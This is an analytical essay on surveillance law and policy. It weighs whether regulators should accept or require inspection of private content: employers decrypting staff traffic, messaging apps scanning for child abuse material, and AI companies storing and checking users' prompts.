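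In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld rules that made banks report cash transactions above $10,000. The decision is the closest precedent for a law requiring AI companies to report certain users. Two justices in the majority warned that a significant extension of the reporting requirements would raise difficult constitutional questions, because financial records reveal so much about a person's activities and beliefs. A report that a customer deposited $12,000 in cash reveals much less than a transcript of a conversation. *Shultz* would therefore support a duty to report narrow facts about an account more readily than a duty to hand over the text of its conversations.

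### Reading employees' traffic

Bogdan Bărbulescu, an engineer in Romania, opened a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. In July 2007 the company recorded his messages for about a week. When he denied using the account for personal messages, it produced 45 pages of his conversations, including intimate ones with his fiancée, and dismissed him.

In 2017 the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights decided by eleven votes to six that the Romanian courts had failed to protect Bărbulescu's private life. Company rules banned personal use of work computers, but the Romanian courts had not established that he knew in advance how far the monitoring would go or that the company might read his messages. The Grand Chamber said national courts should check whether the employee had clear notice, how much the employer monitored and for how long, what its reasons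 were, whether something less intrusive would have worked, what the consequences were for the employee, and what safeguards were in place.

The French data protection authority, the CNIL, applied similar ideas to TLS interception in its 2015 guidance, *Analyse de flux HTTPS*. It accepts that an employer may decrypt traffic to protect its systems, for example against malware. The employer has to explain to staff what it analyses, what it keeps and which sites it exempts. Administrators should have tightly limited access. Logs may record a malicious file, its source and its destination, but should not record usernames and passwords. The employer should keep alert data for no more than six months.

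Under these rules the bank could probably run a proxy that blocks malware and customer names, if it told Ben and exempted medical sites. A searchable archive of his chatbot prompts would be much harder to defend. Telling him about the archive would not be enough, because notice is only one of the factors and the bank could provide its own chatbot instead.

### Which rules had AI-enabled threats in view

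Almost none of them did. Where AI appears at all, it is mostly a tool for the people doing the scanning.

| Rule | The problem it addressed | How AI comes in |
|---|---|---|
| French law in *La Quadrature du Net* | Terrorism | As software for analysing data |
| *Podchasov* | Access to terrorism suspects' chats | It doesn't |
| Regulation (EU) 2026/1881 | Child sexual abuse online | As a way to analyse text and metadata |
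| UK section 121 | Child abuse and terrorist content | As a technology Ofcom could accredit |
| *Jacobsen*, *Warshak*, *Carpenter*, *Shultz* | Drugs, fraud, robbery, financial crime | It doesn't |
| *Bărbulescu* and the CNIL's guidance | Personal use of work systems; malware and leaks | They don't |

Some older rules cover AI-enabled crime even though they were not written for it. The 2026 regulation takes its definition of abuse material from a 2011 directive that includes realistic images of a child, so it also covers convincing AI-generated images.

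The 2026 permission covers only child sexual abuse, so a messaging service couldn't use it to scan chats for AI-written phishing and would need its users' consent or another legal ground. The EU's confidentiality rules for messaging protect exchanges between people, so they probably don't cover conversations with a chatbot. Scanning and storing prompts therefore falls mainly under the GDPR and the contract between the company and its customer. Anthropic changed its 30-day rule because customers objected, not because a court or legislature required it.

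## Whether regulators should accept or require inspection

In June 2026, Anthropic's customers had to let it store their prompts or do without its strongest models, though no law required this. Even without a legal order, inspection can become a condition of using or running a service if regulators encourage scanning that they call voluntary, a supplier writes inspection into a contract, or auditors or insurers come to expect it. How much choice remains depends on whether the company could bear the consequences of refusing, and whether the person whose words the software reads can refuse too.

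### Orders, incentives, contracts and audits

Companies have the least choice when a regulator orders them to inspect content. On 16 November 2026 Ofcom finalised rules that require large platforms to look for child sexual abuse material, including images that nobody has fingerprinted (Martin, 2026, *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*). The rules take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them. A platform that objects can go to court or stop operating in the UK. Its users keep more choice, because the rules cover only what they share publicly. Ofcom also said that it has no power under the Online Safety Act to regulate devices. It is less clear whether this prevents it from requiring a scanner inside a messaging app, since the Act does apply to the service that runs the app.

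"Voluntary" scanning is harder to judge. Under the Council's 2025 text for the EU's child abuse law, services must assess how likely offenders are to misuse them and take "all reasonable mitigation measures". According to the Global Encryption Coalition's *GEC Steering Committee Statement on Council of the EU Position* (2025), the text treats any feature for sharing pictures as raising a messenger's risk and lists scanning unencrypted chats as one way to reduce it. Maria Entuc writes in an article on the text that companies that scan can also get funding for detection software and a better risk score. She concludes that refusing puts companies at such a disadvantage that few will do it.

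Entuc's evidence for this pressure is that Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap kept scanning after the EU's permission lapsed in April. But the Council's incentives were not law then, so this mainly suggests that large companies want to scan. The pressure would be stronger on smaller services. A company would have a real choice if a regulator gave equal credit for other measures on the list, such as letting users control who can contact them. Ana has little choice either way, because she can avoid the scan only by leaving the service. Stefan von Raumer, president of the German Bar Association, told Reuter's outlet that voluntary participation by providers doesn't make mass surveillance without suspicion lawful.

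Governments can also apply pressure without legislation. In June 2026 Keir Starmer, then the UK's prime minister, announced a plan to have devices scanned for nude images and set out what the government expected of companies such as Apple and Google. The messaging service Signal called the plan "mass surveillance", according to TechSpot's *Signal attacks UK plan to scan devices for nude images* (2026).

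Anthropic's 30-day storage rule is a contract term. Large customers could avoid it by using older models or switching to OpenAI, and their objections changed the rule within three months. Consumers can also switch, but they can't negotiate the terms. If every leading AI company adopted the same rule, switching would no longer help either group.

Pressure to inspect traffic can also come from auditors and insurers, which is easy to overlook. NIST's catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, tells operators of the most sensitive US government systems to make encrypted traffic visible to their monitoring tools. The operator decides which traffic this covers, so it can leave out staff's private mail. An insurer might be less flexible. If it charged a bank 20% more for not decrypting web traffic, the bank might buy a proxy to satisfy the questionnaire without anyone having to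 show that the proxy stops attacks, and employees would have no way to appeal. If the insurer instead asked whether the bank can detect stolen data, the bank could use software on staff laptops.

### The case for accepting inspection

*Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* quotes a child-rights coalition that wants companies to have lasting permission to scan for all forms of child sexual abuse, including grooming. At least nine EU governments want the same scope. The child in an abuse image never agreed to its circulation and usually can't report it, so a rule that requires a complaint before inspection protects that child poorly.

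Rashid, May-Chahal and Peersman, in *Weakening end-to-end encryption considered harmful*, object that a measure protecting one group often exposes others to harm. For example, a teenager may need a private chat to tell a friend about an abusive parent. Supporters of scanning can reply that this is a reason to choose the design that harms others least, such as blocking a known image without reporting it. That is a good reply, but it doesn't defend the broader scanning that the nine governments want. As evidence for scanning, Spain's representative cited more than 1,000 abuse videos that civil society groups had found on TikTok. If outsiders could find the videos, they were presumably not in private messages, so the finding mainly supports better checks on public posts.

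In cybersecurity, the main argument for inspection is that attackers move fast. When a model can find and exploit a flaw within 90 minutes, as in the Argentine case that Loui described, a defence that waits for someone to notice and complain is too slow. The NCSC instead responds to this speed by recommending quick patching. Defenders of prompt monitoring can answer that the AI company can stop an attack before it reaches any victim. This is true of attacks that use a hosted model, but it supports checking each request more than storing requests for a month, since storage is for finding attackers who work slowly.

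AI companies can also argue that a check adds little intrusion because they already hold the content. US law leaves them plenty of room to read it. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (De Mello Barreto, 2025) lists exceptions to the law on reading users' communications, including consent, the ordinary course of business, and protecting the company's rights and property. But many people doubt that accepting a privacy policy amounts to consent, and a customer who sends text to get an answer hasn't asked the company to assess them or keep the text. A company's existing access makes a check less intrusive, but it doesn't justify every later use of the content.

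De Mello Barreto compares AI prompts with bank records. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 made US banks record customers' identities and transactions and report large ones. The Supreme Court relied on three features when it upheld the Act in *Shultz*: the government needed legal process to see the records, the duty covered specific kinds of transaction, and the records clearly served law enforcement. De Mello Barreto suggests a law on the same pattern could require AI companies to keep records aimed at catastrophic misuse, such as building biological weapons or attacking critical infrastructure.

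De Mello Barreto acknowledges that prompts are more intimate than bank records. They are also harder to check. A bank applies the $10,000 rule by looking at one number, but an AI company can find an attempt to design a pathogen only by interpreting what everyone writes. Defenders of the bank analogy can reply that the companies' classifiers already do this, so the law would add only a duty to keep what they flag. That reply works as long as companies run the checks by choice. If the law also required the checks, the analogy would no longer cover the most intrusive part, which is interpreting everyone's writing.

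### The case against requiring it

By 1 December 2026, 594 scientists in 34 countries had signed *Concerns of scientists and researchers Regarding the Proposed Detection Measures* (2026), an open letter urging EU governments to reject indiscriminate scanning. They mainly object that a measure aimed at a few offenders puts everyone at risk. They compare on-device scanning to a camera in every living room that looks for domestic disputes and forwards the footage to the police.

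For known images, the signatories argue that all widely used perceptual hashes are much less precise and secure than their makers stated, and that attackers could exploit this to get hundreds of thousands of people falsely accused. PhotoDNA's reported error rate of one in 50 billion doesn't necessarily contradict this, because it describes accidental matches and doesn't measure how easily someone can make a harmless picture match on purpose.

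An earlier letter by scientists gave a similar warning. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection replied that people can also set off false fire alarms, and that society punishes them instead of closing the fire brigade. It added that forging a match without access to the list takes far more work than pulling an alarm. The comparison is fair for wasted police time, but a forged match also casts suspicion on a particular person. Human review would catch most forgeries, so the weakness in the EU's current rules is that companies may report known images without it.

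The signatories see no sign that anyone can reliably detect new abuse images or grooming with an error rate below a few percent. Thorn's figure is 0.1%, but abuse is so rare in private messages that most alarms would be false at either rate.

**New purposes.** The signatories warn that a less democratic government could use the same scanner to find memes that mock it. Legislators in democracies also consider extending such duties. The Congressional Research Service's *The Fourth Amendment and the Internet* mentions US proposals to apply reporting rules like those for child abuse material to more crimes. Park (2025) examines one, the Cooper Davis Act, which would make providers report drug offences. Park objects that whether something is a drug offence depends heavily on context, whereas a known abuse image is illegal almost wherever it appears.

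*Myth Busting Facts on EU CSA Regulation* (2023), from the child-rights coalition ECLAG, replies that misuse would be virtually impossible because detection would follow a risk assessment, several reviews and a court order. This was a reasonable answer when the EU was debating detection orders, but it doesn't cover voluntary scanning, which needs no order.

The signatories are also concerned about the concentration of readable data. When a person is flagged, their pictures, identity and location may go to the authorities and the authorities' software suppliers, who could keep the data for years. The signatories cite NCMEC, which analyses tens of millions of images a year with software from the data company Palantir. NCMEC can fairly answer that it has to combine reports to see when two concern the same child. Limits on what companies send and how long recipients keep it would reduce the danger,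 but they wouldn't help someone whose picture should never have left the phone.

Finally, the offenders who matter most may avoid inspection. The signatories consider current hash matching easy to evade. De Mello Barreto notes that a user whom one AI company bans can move to another company's model, and sees this as a reason for a central system that warns other developers, though such a system can't reach anyone who runs an open model at home. Levy and Robinson reply that catching careless offenders is still worthwhile. Their argument is convincing for checks that intrude little on privacy, but much weaker for a scan of everyone's private messages.

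The signatories would allow scanning only of suspects whom a judicial authority has identified. But police often learn of a suspect from a scan, so narrower scanning would mean fewer leads. Neither side can say how many children that would affect, because nobody can yet connect most reports to their outcomes.

### Why a duty to report may reward not looking

De Mello Barreto points out that a duty to report without a duty to search, like the US rule on child sexual abuse material, can discourage searching, since a company that finds nothing has nothing to report. AI companies could go further and make searching impossible by moving models onto users' devices or adopting homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Both would also improve privacy, so a regulator couldn't easily tell whether a company had adopted them to protect users or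 to avoid reporting.

Requiring American companies to inspect private content could turn their scans into government searches. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2020) warns that defendants would then likely go free. A company that screens accounts on its own initiative avoids this problem, as a federal appeals court confirmed for the messaging app Kik in *United States v. Guard* (summarised by Mondaq). Kosseff (2021), in *Online Service Providers and the Fight Against Child Exploitation*, describes the line platforms have to walk as fine and sometimes untenable.

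A law could try to find a middle ground between accepting and requiring inspection by forbidding companies to deliberately avoid learning about illegal activity, as the Cooper Davis Act would. Park thinks this ban would push providers into large automated searches, because searching everything is the easiest way for a company to prove that it complied. A defendant could then argue that the government had in effect ordered the search.

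The incentive not to look may be weaker than de Mello Barreto fears. Google, Meta and Microsoft have worked for years under a rule that requires them to report child sexual abuse material they find but not to search for it. They still scan, partly because they don't want it on their services. AI companies have similar reasons to stop attackers, but a record of misuse can also embarrass them or support a lawsuit. A regulator could reduce those risks without ordering any search, by requiring companies to publish what they check for and by not treating a high number of findings as a sign of a badly run service.

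European lawmakers have more options. DOTEurope's *Prevention and combating CSA* (2024), a legal opinion for an association of internet companies, proposes trying less intrusive measures first and allowing voluntary detection under conditions. Alternatively, it suggests letting a provider ask the authorities to begin the procedure for a detection order. This would give the company a clear legal basis and bring in an outside decision-maker. In the United States, the same request could turn a private search into a government search.

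### Conditions for a gateway, a messaging app and an AI company

Supporters and opponents of inspection propose many of the same safeguards. De Mello Barreto would have automated systems look only for predefined indicators of catastrophic risk, ban the bulk transfer of unflagged conversations, and require deletion after a set period unless a warrant preserves the data. Police could not use the data for lesser crimes, independent boards would watch for attempts to use it for new purposes, and people could sue over misuse of their data. Entuc adds human review before any report to the police, independent tests for bias, and a legal limit on how far a company's risk score, funding or protection can depend on scanning.

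The table applies seven conditions to the three main places where software reads private content.

| Condition | Company gateway | Messaging app | AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of need | Attacks that mail filters and laptop software missed | Offenders whom user reports and account data don't reveal | Misuse that checks on single requests missed |
| Narrow target | Malware and customer records, not private mail | Known images, or suspects named by a judge | Severe misuse of the most capable models |
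| Independent audit | Test of how the proxy checks certificates | Image list and matching software | Detection rules, again after each update |
| Published error rates | To staff | To the public, for each technology | To the public, for each subject |
| Notice and appeal | Notice beforehand; appeal to someone other than the manager | Notice to all users; quick human review of a block | Notice beforehand; human review before a ban or police report |
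| Deletion | Alert data after a few months | Unflagged messages at once | Stored prompts after a fixed period |
| Expiry date | When the bank renews the product | A date in the law | When open models can do the same damage |

The bank can prove need most easily, because it can test its own proxy with planted attacks. AI companies have the necessary data but haven't published it. Messaging apps have the hardest time proving need, because nobody knows how many offenders go undetected.

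The right target for scanning also depends on where it happens. The German Bar Association wants scanning to cover only known material and individual suspects, on a judge's order, with protection for lawyers' communications. These limits suit a messaging app, where scanning may lead to a criminal case. They make little sense at the gateway, because malware arrives before there is anyone to suspect, or for an AI company checking a new account's first request. In those two settings, limiting what the software looks for protects people better than limiting whose text it reads.

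Regulators of messaging services have options between scanning everyone and waiting for a judge's approval. Alexandersson reports that some EU governments might accept searches directed at parts of a service and, where possible, at individual users. Ofcom's revised guidance lets platforms judge a whole encrypted group by its picture, its description, or coded terms backed by a police report. Platforms can do this without reading messages, but Ofcom concedes that it may interfere significantly with privacy, and an innocent member could suffer because of the group's name.

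Appeals are simple at a bank, where both sides can see the blocked file. Under OpenAI's new system, a customer may have to give up its privacy to appeal, so a reviewer outside the AI company would be a better judge.

An expiry date on permission to scan private messages helps only if evidence about the scanning arrives before the deadline. Lawmakers extended the EU's temporary permission in 2024 and, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026), again this July, although the Commission still lacked the data to judge whether the scanning was proportionate. A better rule would end the permission automatically unless companies had published their error rates and governments had counted the results.

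Under these conditions, regulators have good reason to accept a narrowly configured company gateway but little reason to require one, since a firm may do as well with software on its laptops. They can also accept messaging apps checking unencrypted chats for known images, but an order to scan everyone would be neither necessary nor well targeted. Requiring AI companies to keep records of attempts at catastrophic misuse is the most plausible of the three requirements, because the possible harm is so large and the companies already hold the text. Before imposing it, lawmakers should find out how many such attempts the companies miss by checking each request separately.
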